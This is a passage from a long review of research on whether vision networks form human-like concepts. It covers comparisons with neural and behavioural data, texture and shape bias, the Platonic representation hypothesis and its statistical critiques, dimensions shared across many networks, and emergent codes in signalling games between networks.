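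Better networks have not steadily become better models of the brain. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, estimates that networks account for only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. This share has hardly changed in ten years. He cites a 2025 study in which networks more than about 70% accurate predicted these neurons less well than less accurate ones did, and also agreed less well with human judgements. Another 2025 study found that training on more data kept improving networks' agreement with behaviour, while their match with neurons levelled off.

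Mineault also discusses an experiment that reversed the usual test by predicting a network's units from neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from units, which suggests that networks respond to many properties that the brain ignores. The usual test can't reveal such properties because the weighted sum can give the units that track them a weight of zero. A network with 100 useful units and 900 that track something no brain responds to can still predict neurons well. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) found that among 162 networks, those that shared more dimensions with other networks were better at predicting both neurons and human judgements.

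### Texture and shape

Networks and people seem to differ in how much they rely on texture when grouping objects. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published tests using altered pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while ImageNet classifiers of the time often answered "elephant". Grouping by shape and grouping by texture give the same labels on ordinary photographs, because cats nearly always have cat fur. But they are different concepts, and English nouns for objects mostly follow shape, as do young children's guesses about what new names refer to.

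Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, give the usual score for these tests:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Newer networks have a shape bias closer to people's, but this score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network, shown 100 pictures, gives the shape's name 20 times and the texture's name 60 times. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. A second network gives each name 20 times and something else 60 times. Its shape bias is 50%, although it recognised no more shapes than the first. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes this objection and offers a test that avoids the problem. A program generates 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain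 the same patches, so a network that ignores their arrangement can't tell them apart.

Networks differed widely on this test. The best ones combined distant parts of the picture, and they lost their ability when the researchers prevented this. BagNet, which is designed to look only at small pieces, performed at chance. At least some networks therefore use global shape, and the study suggests that good vision requires both global shape and local detail rather than a preference for one.

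Researchers still disagree about the older finding that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They criticise the conflict test and instead suppress one kind of clue at a time to see how much a network relies on it. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, do have this bias and will keep it however much data they get. Part of the dispute may be about what counts as a shape. The curve of a beak is a shape, but a network can detect it in one small patch without registering the outline of the bird.

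dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes September 2026 research in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, and others kept the fur or surface pattern but lost the outline. The networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. When the researchers filled the outlines of cats and butterflies with small crosses, people still named the animals easily, while most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Image-text models were closer to people overall, but lost that advantage when the task depended on the overall form. Training on captions may teach a network that cats and butterflies are both animals without teaching it to recognize a cat from an outline filled with crosses.

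These failures raise the question of why networks predict brain activity as well as they do. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) attributes the match to texture-like representations that networks and brains share, rather than to global form. It disputes the common view that networks and brains recognise objects by the same computations, and notes that improving a network's object recognition doesn't reliably improve its predictions of neural responses.

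"Texture-like" has a fairly exact meaning in this work. One standard description of a texture takes two units, a and b, multiplies their activations at each position p in the picture and averages the products:

G_ab = (1/P) Σ_p a(p) b(p),

where P is the number of positions. Moving the activations around together changes the order of the products but not their average. If one unit responds to eyes and another to fur, G records how strong they are and how often they occur in the same place, but not whether the eyes are above the nose. The description is good enough for gravel, which remains gravel when someone stirs it, but a stirred face is no longer a face.

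Loke and Scholte (2024) had proposed a similar explanation. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people looking at natural pictures and at versions that kept only the texture or only the object. This let them test whether networks predict brain activity mainly through the brain's response to texture.

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner studied brain regions that respond to particular categories of object. Activity there distinguished one category from another, but not a natural picture from a scrambled version with the same visual features in a different arrangement. ImageNet-trained networks were similarly insensitive to the scrambling. People notice it at once, so some other part of the brain, or some further use of the same activity, must register the arrangement. A network can therefore match these regions closely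 and still lack what people use to tell a scrambled picture of a dog from a natural one.

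## Whether different networks agree, and whether that shows they track reality

Comparing a network with people can show that they group objects alike, but rarely why, because most networks learn from labels, captions or photographs that people chose. Researchers have therefore also compared networks with one another. If networks with different designs, training methods and data arrive at the same structure, that structure may come from the world rather than from our vocabulary. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if something else they share could explain it, just as two surveyors' matching maps of a coastline would be if both had traced an older map.

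### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gave this argument its best-known form. It claims that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. On this view, a photograph of a dalmatian on a sofa and its caption are two shadows of one event. As a network gets better at modelling either images or text, it has to capture more about the events behind them, so networks trained on images and networks trained on text should become more alike.

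Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect different networks to agree. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that does many tasks. If there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, whereas small ones may learn different substitutes. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, large ones more strongly, which narrows the range further.

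To measure agreement, they first compute how similar a network makes any two inputs,

K(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i)·f(x_j),

where f(x) is the network's vector for x. Only the relations between inputs count. If we rotate all of a network's vectors together, the activation of every unit may change, but the similarities stay the same. Two networks can therefore agree perfectly in this sense without having a single unit in common.

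For each input, a program then lists the k inputs that are nearest to it in network A and in network B, and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

agreement = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If k is 10 and six of the ten pictures nearest to a dalmatian are the same in both networks, that dalmatian contributes 0.6.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks in this way on photographs of places. Networks that did well on a broad set of other visual tasks agreed with one another more than weak networks did. The researchers also compared vision networks with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the vision network only the picture and the language model only the caption, then checked whether pictures with similar vectors had captions with similar vectors. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision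 networks. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The comparison with language models is more striking, because DINOv2 learned without captions and the language models learned without pictures. But a caption describes what somebody saw in the picture, so the agreement is partly due to the test material. People also photograph and write about the same things, so both kinds of network learn from the same selection of the world. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that different senses may carry different information. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so networks trained on touch and on sight might never converge completely.

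*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* separates the observation that models agree from the claim that they agree because they have uncovered an underlying reality, and calls that claim unmotivated. It objects that Huh and colleagues refer to knowledge of the probabilities of events in the world without explaining what this knowledge is. Either networks literally know things, which needs an argument, or "knowledge" is a metaphor.

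### What the similarity scores can support

Some of the agreement comes from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger networks get higher scores even if they have nothing in common. One is width, the number of entries in a vector. If two networks produce thousands of numbers for only 1,024 inputs, some numbers in one network will rise and fall with numbers in the other by luck. For standardised, unrelated vectors with d₁ and d₂ entries, the expected sum of their squared covariances over n inputs is

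d₁d₂ / (n − 1),

which grows with the vectors. This inflates centred kernel alignment, or CKA, a common score that compares all the similarities in two networks at once. It has little effect on the overlap between lists of neighbours. By chance, two such lists share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their entries, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, however wide the networks are.

Network depth can also inflate the measured agreement. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks give 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 chance results tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

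To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers, and do this many times. They then find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

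The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the researchers saw no systematic increase with size. The correlation for overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. Networks agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall structure would also have the same neighbourhoods. They caution that their results show where evidence for convergence exists, but don't prove that it happens.

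Two networks can agree on every object's nearest neighbours, and so share the lowest level of conceptual structure, but disagree about how groups of objects relate at the level above. Suppose each network places nine objects in three tight groups: three dogs, three boats and three pieces of crockery. If we compare each object's two nearest neighbours (k = 2), the networks get a perfect score of 1, because those neighbours are always the other two objects in its group. But one network may put the dogs near the boats while the other puts them near the crockery.

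Huh and colleagues mainly measured the overlap between neighbours, so most of their evidence still holds after the correction. But they used it to draw a conclusion about the whole structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) formalise this point in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ordering measures of agreement in a lattice from weak to strong. The convergence claimed in the Platonic hypothesis is at the top, while overlap between neighbours is near the bottom.

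*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on work by Gröger and colleagues to argue that the agreement Huh and colleagues reported may partly reflect random or spurious correlations. The paper connects this with the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a network's state occurs both for wolves and for snow, what makes it a representation of wolves rather than of "wolves or snow"? Shuffling the captions removes matches that arise by luck, but not those that arise from spurious correlations in the training data. If all the networks learned from photographs in which wolves stand in snow, they may all respond to the snow, and their agreement will be real and far above chance.

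Equal performance also doesn't show that networks share a structure. Hebart and his co-workers note that similar behaviour can arise from very different representations, citing *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), in which Kumar and colleagues propose the "fractured entangled representation hypothesis". For example, one network might use a single spot detector for every dalmatian, while another has separate detectors for running, sitting and sleeping dalmatians. Their answers could be identical, but only the first has a single concept of spots that it could apply to a dalmatian in a new posture.

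### What 162 networks have in common

A similarity score shows how much networks agree but not what they agree on, so Hebart and colleagues broke down the similarities in 162 vision networks into dimensions and checked which dimensions recurred. The networks included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, a design based on attention. Some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone.

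Each network received 22,248 photographs, twelve for each kind of object in THINGS. The researchers took the vectors z from the last layer before the output and computed the similarity of every two pictures,

S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²).

This is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate that σ controls. A program then searched for a table W with one row per picture, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that

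S ≈ WWᵀ.

It looked for 50 numbers per picture such that multiplying any two pictures' corresponding numbers and adding the products would approximately give the pictures' similarity. Each of the 50 columns of numbers is a dimension.

To compare two networks, the program paired their dimensions one to one in whatever way gave the best overall match. It scored each pair of columns w and v by the squared cosine,

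(w·v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²).

Suppose a dimension has the values (1, 1, 0) for a dalmatian, a terrier and a teapot, and its partner in another network has (1, 0, 0). Their match is 0.5. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 networks, after a correction for chance that also uses shuffling.

The 8,100 dimensions scored from nearly zero to 0.54. No dimension could be expected to reach 1, since repeated analyses of the same network matched each other with a median of only 0.84. Even so, the networks shared only part of their structure. The shared dimensions were spread widely across the networks, 80% of which had at least one dimension in the most shared quarter and at least one in the least shared quarter. When the researchers replaced the photographs with pictures of objects in cluttered rooms, the ranking of the networks changed little (correlation 0.81).

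To find out what the dimensions meant, the researchers selected 1,059 representative ones and showed people the 64 pictures with the highest values on each. The 432 people who passed an attention check said whether the pictures had a concept in common, an appearance, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions, but for only 4% of the most shared. In 80% of the most shared dimensions, the pictures had a concept in common, with or without a similar appearance. The proportion with only an appearance in common was about the same at every level of sharing.

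Individual raters gave the majority answer only about 65% of the time, so the label of any one dimension is uncertain. A check without raters gave the same overall result. The researchers tried to predict each dimension from a text model's vectors for the objects' names and, separately, from simple properties of the pictures, such as brightness and colour. More universal dimensions tended to be easier to predict from the names (a correlation of 0.62), but not from the simple properties (a correlation of zero).

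This result may not contradict the finding by Mahner and colleagues that networks' dimensions are mainly visual. The 80% applies only to the most shared dimensions and includes mixed ones, which the earlier study counted separately. Raters called only 19% of the dimensions in this layer purely semantic. Most dimensions in a single network are therefore visual, mixed or hard to interpret, while those shared by many networks mostly represent kinds of thing. The two studies, which Mahner and Hebart both worked on, also extracted their dimensions differently, which could account for some of the difference in their results.

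### Where the shared dimensions come from

If human words produced the shared dimensions, networks trained on captions should have more of them. The researchers compared nine networks that learned from the same collection of pictures, using images alone, captions or both. The caption-trained networks had slightly lower scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine networks are too few to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction, but the comparison gives no evidence that captions are necessary. A network's design, size and accuracy on ImageNet also made no reliable difference, nor did switching from ImageNet to a larger version of it.

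The training task did matter in one comparison of networks that had the same design and training pictures but had learned different tasks. Those that classified objects or scenes had the most shared dimensions, and the one that removed noise from pictures had the fewest. All of them scored low compared with the other networks in the study. The classification networks learned from human labels, so human categories may have contributed to this result. A stricter test of the argument from agreement would calculate universality only among networks that had never received labels or captions, preferably including some whose training pictures nobody had selected.

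Another control shows that networks can agree without learning. The researchers scored 79 network designs with random weights against one another. Their dimensions had an average universality of 0.223, compared with 0.196 when the trained networks were scored against one another. The averages come from different sets of networks, so the small difference means little, but the untrained networks clearly agree. They do so because they perform similar calculations on the same pictures. Against the trained networks they scored only 0.047, barely above the 0.030 for random noise, so what they share is different from what training adds.

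The dimensions that trained networks share also relate to brain activity and human judgments. Networks with higher universality better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques (correlation 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). The researchers also split each network's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half. The more shared half predicted 42% of people's choices and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Among untrained networks, universality was unrelated to how well they predicted the neurons' activity, but networks with higher universality still predicted people's choices better.

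The macaques are the more useful comparison because no label or caption shaped their neurons, so simple copying of our vocabulary would not explain why networks match them. Hebart and his co-workers suggest, plausibly, that shared dimensions may reflect the visual world itself, which shapes both brains and networks. They also found that universality rose in eight of nine networks given extra training on human similarity judgements. This result is equally consistent with human judgements following the structure of the world and with the networks' shared dimensions being partly human to begin with.

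The dimensions unique to one network, most of which people can't interpret, matter about as much to how it arranges objects as the ones it shares with other networks. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's similarities between objects. Within a typical network, the correlation between this loss and a dimension's universality was only 0.08.

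The choice of networks and pictures limits what the study can show about the world. Engineers built most of these networks for tasks that people find useful, and the photographs show everyday objects, mostly one at a time. Hebart and his co-workers acknowledge both points. If they had included networks built to track plankton or cracks in concrete, with matching pictures, the most widely shared dimensions might have been quite different. Their method also can't recover features in superposition, so some of the dimensions that seemed unique to one network or meaningless may be mixtures of features that other networks have too.

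### Patterns that people can't see

Patterns that people can't see can still help a network classify pictures correctly. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change a network's answer. They altered photographs of many kinds so that a trained network classified them as, say, cats, and then labelled them "cat". A person looking at this collection would see dogs, trucks and ships with the wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on such pictures did far better than chance at classifying ordinary photographs correctly. The faint patterns added to the altered pictures must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures of cats, where they help to predict the label.

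This work supports Freiesleben's conclusion that networks also learn concepts people don't use, such as certain textures. The patterns meet the working definition of a concept, because the network sorts pictures by them and uses the result. They also complicate the argument from agreement. A picture altered to mislead one network often misleads others, so networks can agree on something that no person would recognise as a reason to call a picture a cat.

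In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether such patterns are real regularities that science could study or artefacts of the way networks process pictures. A pattern can be useful even if it is an artefact. The flare around a lamp in a photograph comes from the camera lens, but it is a good clue that there is a lamp. By contrast, many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people can't, and these are as real as the colour of the petals. One could test a pattern by changing the camera, the file format and the design of the network. A pattern that came from image compression should disappear when somebody photographs the same animals with different equipment, while one that came from the fine structure of cat fur should remain.

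Boge (2023), whom Freiesleben cites, argues that networks develop only proxies for concepts. A proxy functions as a concept in some contexts but lacks its meaning and its relations to other concepts. He nevertheless agrees with Buckner that networks could find proxies for scientifically meaningful concepts that people don't have. The 162-network study offers limited newer evidence that dimensions people can't interpret are not always meaningless. When raters disagreed about a visual dimension, the dissenters most often chose "neither", and the researchers note that dimensions few networks share often capture subtle textures that can look like nothing in particular. This leaves open Buckner's question of whether those textures belong to the objects or to the photographs.

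### Natural kinds

Philosophers consider natural kinds, which exist regardless of what people want, especially suitable for scientific inference. For example, once we know that a sample is gold, we also know its density, melting point and how it will react with acids, although we needed none of these properties to identify it. We can't infer such properties from knowing that something belongs to the kind "things on my desk".

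Quine held that people have an innate capacity to judge similarity and find natural kinds. Freiesleben points out that if networks developed the same kinds as people just by learning to predict, then people might also have acquired their kinds by solving prediction problems, without an innate sense for them. The networks would have to find those kinds without our labels, or their success would only show that the labels were good.

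Agreement between networks can't establish that they track reality, because a network trained on pictures can only group things by what shows in pictures. Jewellers, for example, use the name jade for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemical composition but can look almost the same. Any number of networks might put both in one group because they reflect light in similar ways. That similarity is real, but a mineralogist would still separate the two minerals, and adding more networks would not reveal the error.

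Scientists discovered the difference through tests that a network can't run on a photograph, such as weighing and analysing the stones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* similarly suggests that a stronger Platonic hypothesis would need a more active, task-based analysis of representation. One could check whether a network's grouping of animals predicts facts that photographs don't show, such as which animals have lungs. A grouping that put dolphins with sharks would fail this test, even if every network produced it.

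There is also more than one correct grouping for networks to find. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, so sorting materials by element puts them together, while sorting by crystal structure separates them. The difference in structure matters because it explains why diamond scratches glass and graphite rubs off on paper. Both divisions exist regardless of what people want. A network that matched one of them exactly would not match the other, so even perfect agreement among networks free of human influence would not show a one-to-one match with reality as such.

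## Codes that networks invent for themselves

The networks compared so far group pictures, but none has to communicate its groupings to another network. People communicate theirs with symbols, which are discrete, reusable tokens that stand for something and combine by rule. A classifier's class numbers are discrete and reusable, but people chose them and decided which pictures each one covers. To test whether networks can form their own symbols, researchers train them on games they can win only by developing a shared code.

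### The signalling game

Most of these games are variants of one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A network called the sender receives a target picture and outputs a token from a fixed set, such as the numbers 1 to 100, which mean nothing at the start. A second network, the receiver, gets the token and several pictures, including the target, and picks one. Both networks receive a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the target and 0 otherwise.

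A common loss for the sender is

−R log π(w),

where R is the reward and π(w) is the probability that the sender gave to the token w it sent. After a success, training makes that token more likely for that picture, and usually for similar ones too. After a failure, R is 0 and the sender's weights stay the same.

Suppose the objects are a dalmatian, a terrier, a teapot and a cup, and there are only two tokens, A and B. Some objects have to share a token. In each round the sender receives only the target, and the receiver gets the target and one of the other three objects. If the two objects have different tokens, the receiver can always be right. If they share one, it has to guess. When the dogs share A and the crockery shares B, the other object has a different token in two rounds out of three, so the best possible success rate is

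2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

The rate is also 5/6 if the dalmatian shares a token with the cup and the terrier shares one with the teapot. It falls to 3/4 if three objects share one token and the fourth has the other. The reward is therefore highest when the tokens are used equally often, regardless of which objects share a token.

A sender that receives both pictures can do even better without grouping objects. It could output A when the target is the brighter picture and B when it is the darker one. The receiver would then pick the target every time, with two tokens and any number of objects, as long as no two pictures are equally bright. The same dalmatian would get A beside a black teapot and B beside a white cup, so neither token would stand for a kind of thing.

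### Success without shared concepts

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes an early experiment with photographs in which the sender received both pictures. The photographs covered 463 kinds of object from 20 broad categories, such as mammals and weapons. The two networks received the activations of a late layer of VGG, an ImageNet classifier, instead of the pixels. After training, they succeeded in 99% to 100% of rounds.

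To see what the tokens stood for, the researchers grouped the objects by the token the sender used most often for each. They measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. One sender used 58 of its 100 tokens, and its groups were 46% pure, versus about 19% when the researchers shuffled the tokens. Another design used only two tokens, which seemed to separate living from non-living things, though not cleanly.

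Lazaridou and colleagues also tried giving the sender and receiver different pictures of the same kinds of object. The sender might get a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so the networks couldn't rely on details of one photograph. The networks still succeeded, and purity rose slightly. The researchers concluded that the tokens captured general properties of the objects.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both versions and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared how similar the pictures were to one another in the sender, the receiver and the VGG activations that both networks started from. When the same-picture game succeeded, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98, but each correlated with VGG's at only 0.33. Pictures of the same kind of object had become less similar. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82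 in VGG to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

They then replaced the pictures with random noise. Networks trained on the same-picture game still succeeded in 95% of rounds, and those trained on the different-picture game in 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the sender's preferred token changed in more than 99% of cases, as would be expected if the sender used a rule such as "the brighter of the two".

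Success on noise doesn't by itself prove that the tokens ignored objects in photographs. Two people who know the word "dog" could also agree to call one patch of noise "the brighter one". The avocados are stronger evidence, because a sender that used its tokens for kinds of object would be expected to group the avocados together. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) points out that inputs from pretrained networks like VGG already contain information about which objects are present. The communicating networks therefore started with something close to human categories and moved away from them during training.

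*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that networks could easily win such games by computing a hash code, a short string derived from low-level details of a picture, perhaps even from its pixels. Computers use hash codes to check whether two files are identical, which requires no information about what the files contain.

The tokens came much closer to English, and were easier for people to understand, when Lazaridou and colleagues taught the sender English names instead of leaving the networks to invent the whole code. In half of its training rounds, the sender had to label ImageNet pictures with one of 100 names, each tied to one of its tokens. Purity rose to 70%. In a follow-up game, people received the sender's word and had to pick the right one of two pictures. They chose correctly 68% of the time, although the game used other photographs, most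 of which showed nothing the sender had a name for. For a stretch of sea, the sender output "dolphin", and all ten people who saw this pair chose correctly.

### How the task shapes the code

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, show mathematically why picking a picture is such a weak test. They call a code semantically consistent if pictures that share a message are, on average, more alike than pictures in general:

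Σ_m P(m) Var(X | m) < Var(X),

where X is the picture, P(m) is how often the sender uses message m, and Var measures how spread out the pictures are. They prove that a code can be optimal for picking the target without meeting this condition. Even messages assigned at random can be optimal.

The condition does hold for every optimal code in a different game, in which the receiver has to reconstruct the target from the message alone and the loss is the squared distance between the target and the reconstruction. For example, the four objects could be placed on a line by similarity, with the dalmatian at 0, the terrier at 1, the teapot at 9 and the cup at 10. The receiver's best answer to a message is the average position of the objects that share it. If the two dogs share a token, that average is 0.5, so the squared error for each dog is 0.25.

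| Objects that share a token | Best success at picking | Average squared error in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| dalmatian and terrier; teapot and cup | 83% | 0.25 |
| dalmatian and cup; terrier and teapot | 83% | 20.5 |
| dalmatian, terrier and teapot; cup alone | 75% | 12.2 |

The variance of all four objects is also 20.5, so the code in the second row fails the condition, although it is one of the best for picking.

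These proofs assume a receiver that can learn any code, however arbitrary. A real network more easily learns to treat similar pictures alike, which makes sensible groups somewhat more likely in either game. Reconstruction also guarantees only that pictures in the same group are close together in the space where the loss measures distance. If the loss compares pixels, a white dog on snow may be closer to a white teapot on a tablecloth than to a black dog at night.

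### Sharing a code among many networks

A code known to only one pair of networks isn't much like a language. In many experiments, some networks only send and others only receive, so a receiver can learn each sender's private code separately. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of networks that take turns sending and receiving. After a round, the receiver also learns to produce the token it just received for that target.

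In a game with ten photographs of celebrities' faces per round, ten networks that alternated between sending and receiving succeeded 97% of the time, and two of them would choose the same token for the same scene with a probability of 83%. With five permanent senders and five permanent receivers, the networks still succeeded 89% of the time, but that probability was only 14%. The senders had developed different tokens for the same things, and the receivers had learned them all.

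A new network also learned a code more easily when the existing networks agreed on it more. It needed about 10,000 rounds to reach 95% success when the existing networks had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when they had trained with the strongest imitation.

The tokens still don't match English words. In the face game, one token was associated with smiling, youth and blond hair, among other things, and another with being male, grey-haired and not young. Toquebiau and colleagues describe these as bundles of related attributes rather than single concepts. The networks received the pictures as DINOv2 vectors, so no labels or captions suggested the bundles, although the choice of celebrities must have influenced which attributes occurred together.

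The way the sender chooses a token may also contribute. It scores each token w by how much better it fits the target t than the other pictures j:

score(w) = sim(t, w) − max over j of sim(j, w).

(The researchers use a smooth approximation of the maximum.) Suppose token 5 has a similarity of 4 with the target and 3.8 with another face, while token 9 has similarities of 3 and 1. Subtracting gives scores of 0.2 and 2, so the sender prefers token 9 even though token 5 fits the target better. The sender's choice of token therefore depends on which other pictures appear with the target. The students in the experiment by Rosch and colleagues, by contrast, nearly always wrote "chair" whatever the other pictures were.

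The game also determines how many tokens a code needs. In the ManyNames scenes, people had given most objects several names. On these scenes, about four tokens made up 95% of the networks' messages, and the networks succeeded more than 99% of the time. They had to tell the target from only one other object, so a larger vocabulary would have brought almost no extra reward.

These games also don't require a one-to-one code. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that several inputs can share a message and several messages can stand for the same input, as with homonyms and synonyms in human languages.

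### Networks that see differently

Two networks that represent pictures differently may be unable to share every distinction that each can make. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) connected seven trained vision networks of different designs through small added layers, keeping their original weights fixed. Pairs of different networks found the target picture in 95% to 99% of rounds. A new network could learn an existing code faster than the enlarged group could develop one from scratch.

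However, the messages in their main experiments were lists of 16 or 64 continuous numbers, not discrete symbols. Six of the seven networks had also learned from human labels, which may have given them similar categories to begin with.

Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, avoided both problems. Their networks exchanged sequences of five tokens from a set of 100, and their vision parts had learned without labels or captions. They also had no shared reward. One network proposes a sequence c* for a picture, and the other compares it with its own sequence c. It accepts the proposal with probability

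min(1, p(v | c*) / p(v | c)),

where v is its own vector for the picture and p(v | c) is how probable that vector is, given the sequence. If the vector is half as probable under the proposal as under its own sequence, it accepts half the time. It then trains on whichever sequence won.

To test the code, the researchers took a sequence from one network and checked whether it identified the right picture out of ten in the other network. The second column of the table shows how well the two vision networks agree on which pictures are similar.

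| Vision networks | Correlation of similarities | Right picture out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and an identical copy | 1.00 | 75.5% |
| DINOv2 and a smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 62.0% |
| DINOv2 and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures | 0.07 | 35.5% |

All three pairs did better than the 10% expected from guessing. The two sizes of DINOv2 shared 39% fewer sequences than the identical pair, though each sequence covered about as narrow a range of pictures. DINOv2 and MAE shared far fewer sequences, and these covered large, mixed sets of pictures. Their code also followed DINOv2's similarities between pictures more closely than MAE's. Each pairing had only three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

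Agreement alone did not make a code useful. When the networks accepted every proposal, their sequences still agreed well, but they used only three or four different ones, compared with about 91 under the normal rule. With so few sequences, the code could divide images into only three or four groups.

### CATS Net

A different approach, CATS Net, gives each concept its own short vector and lets networks exchange the vectors. Guo, Chen and colleagues describe it in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (*Nature Computational Science*, 2026). The paper opens with Saussure's distinction between a sign's sound and what it signifies, and presents the system as a model of how people detach concepts from what they currently see.

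CATS Net has two modules. The task-solving module receives a picture's features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and answers yes or no. The concept-abstraction module receives a vector of 20 numbers and turns it into gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the activations in the task-solving module:

z = x ⊙ g,

where x is the list of activations, g the list of gates, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a picture of an apple on a branch produces activations of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for round and 0.7 for leafy. An "apple" vector might set the gates to 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves 0.9, 0.72 and 0.07. A "tree" vector might set them to 0.1, 0.1 and 1, which leaves 0.09, 0.08 and 0.7. The same module can therefore answer different questions about one picture, depending on the vector.

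At the start of training, each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gets a random vector. Half the pictures come with their own class's vector and the answer "yes", and the other half with a wrong vector and the answer "no". Training alternates between adjusting the weights of both modules and adjusting the vectors. On new pictures, accuracy ranged from 86% to 100% across classes, compared with 50% for guessing.

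The vectors didn't need to be meaningful for this to work. When Guo and colleagues left them random and trained only the weights, average accuracy was 94.4%, about two points lower than with learned vectors. The gap became large only when they cut each module from three layers to one, which gave 79.3% with random vectors and 95.4% with learned ones. So a large enough network can treat the vector as an arbitrary code for a class, much as English speakers treat the sound of "ox".

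Learned vectors have some conceptual structure. On CIFAR-100, they formed clusters for people, trees, fruit and furniture, among others, though some neighbouring classes, such as mushrooms and snails, seemed to share only a background. Averaged over 30 networks trained on ImageNet, the distances between vectors had a correlation of 0.29 with distances derived from people's odd-one-out choices, but for single networks the correlation was only about 0.07.

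In the most interesting test, the researchers passed a concept from one network to another. A teacher network learned all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and a student network learned 99, with no training pictures labelled with the missing class. The researchers trained a third network to translate the teacher's vectors for the 99 shared classes into the student's, then used it to translate the teacher's vector for the missing class. With this vector, the student gave the right yes-or-no answer 73% of the time on average, across 100 teacher-student pairs, each with a different missing class.

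This is a real transfer of information, but human categories helped at every stage. The student's ResNet-50 had learned from ImageNet's labels, which cover many of the same kinds of thing as CIFAR-100. The translator could match the two sets of vectors only because people had labelled the same 99 classes for both networks. In a related test, Guo and colleagues replaced the learned vectors with word vectors, which a program had derived from how words occur together in text. Given the word vector for a class left out of training, CATS Net scored 75%, about the same as the student with the teacher's vector.

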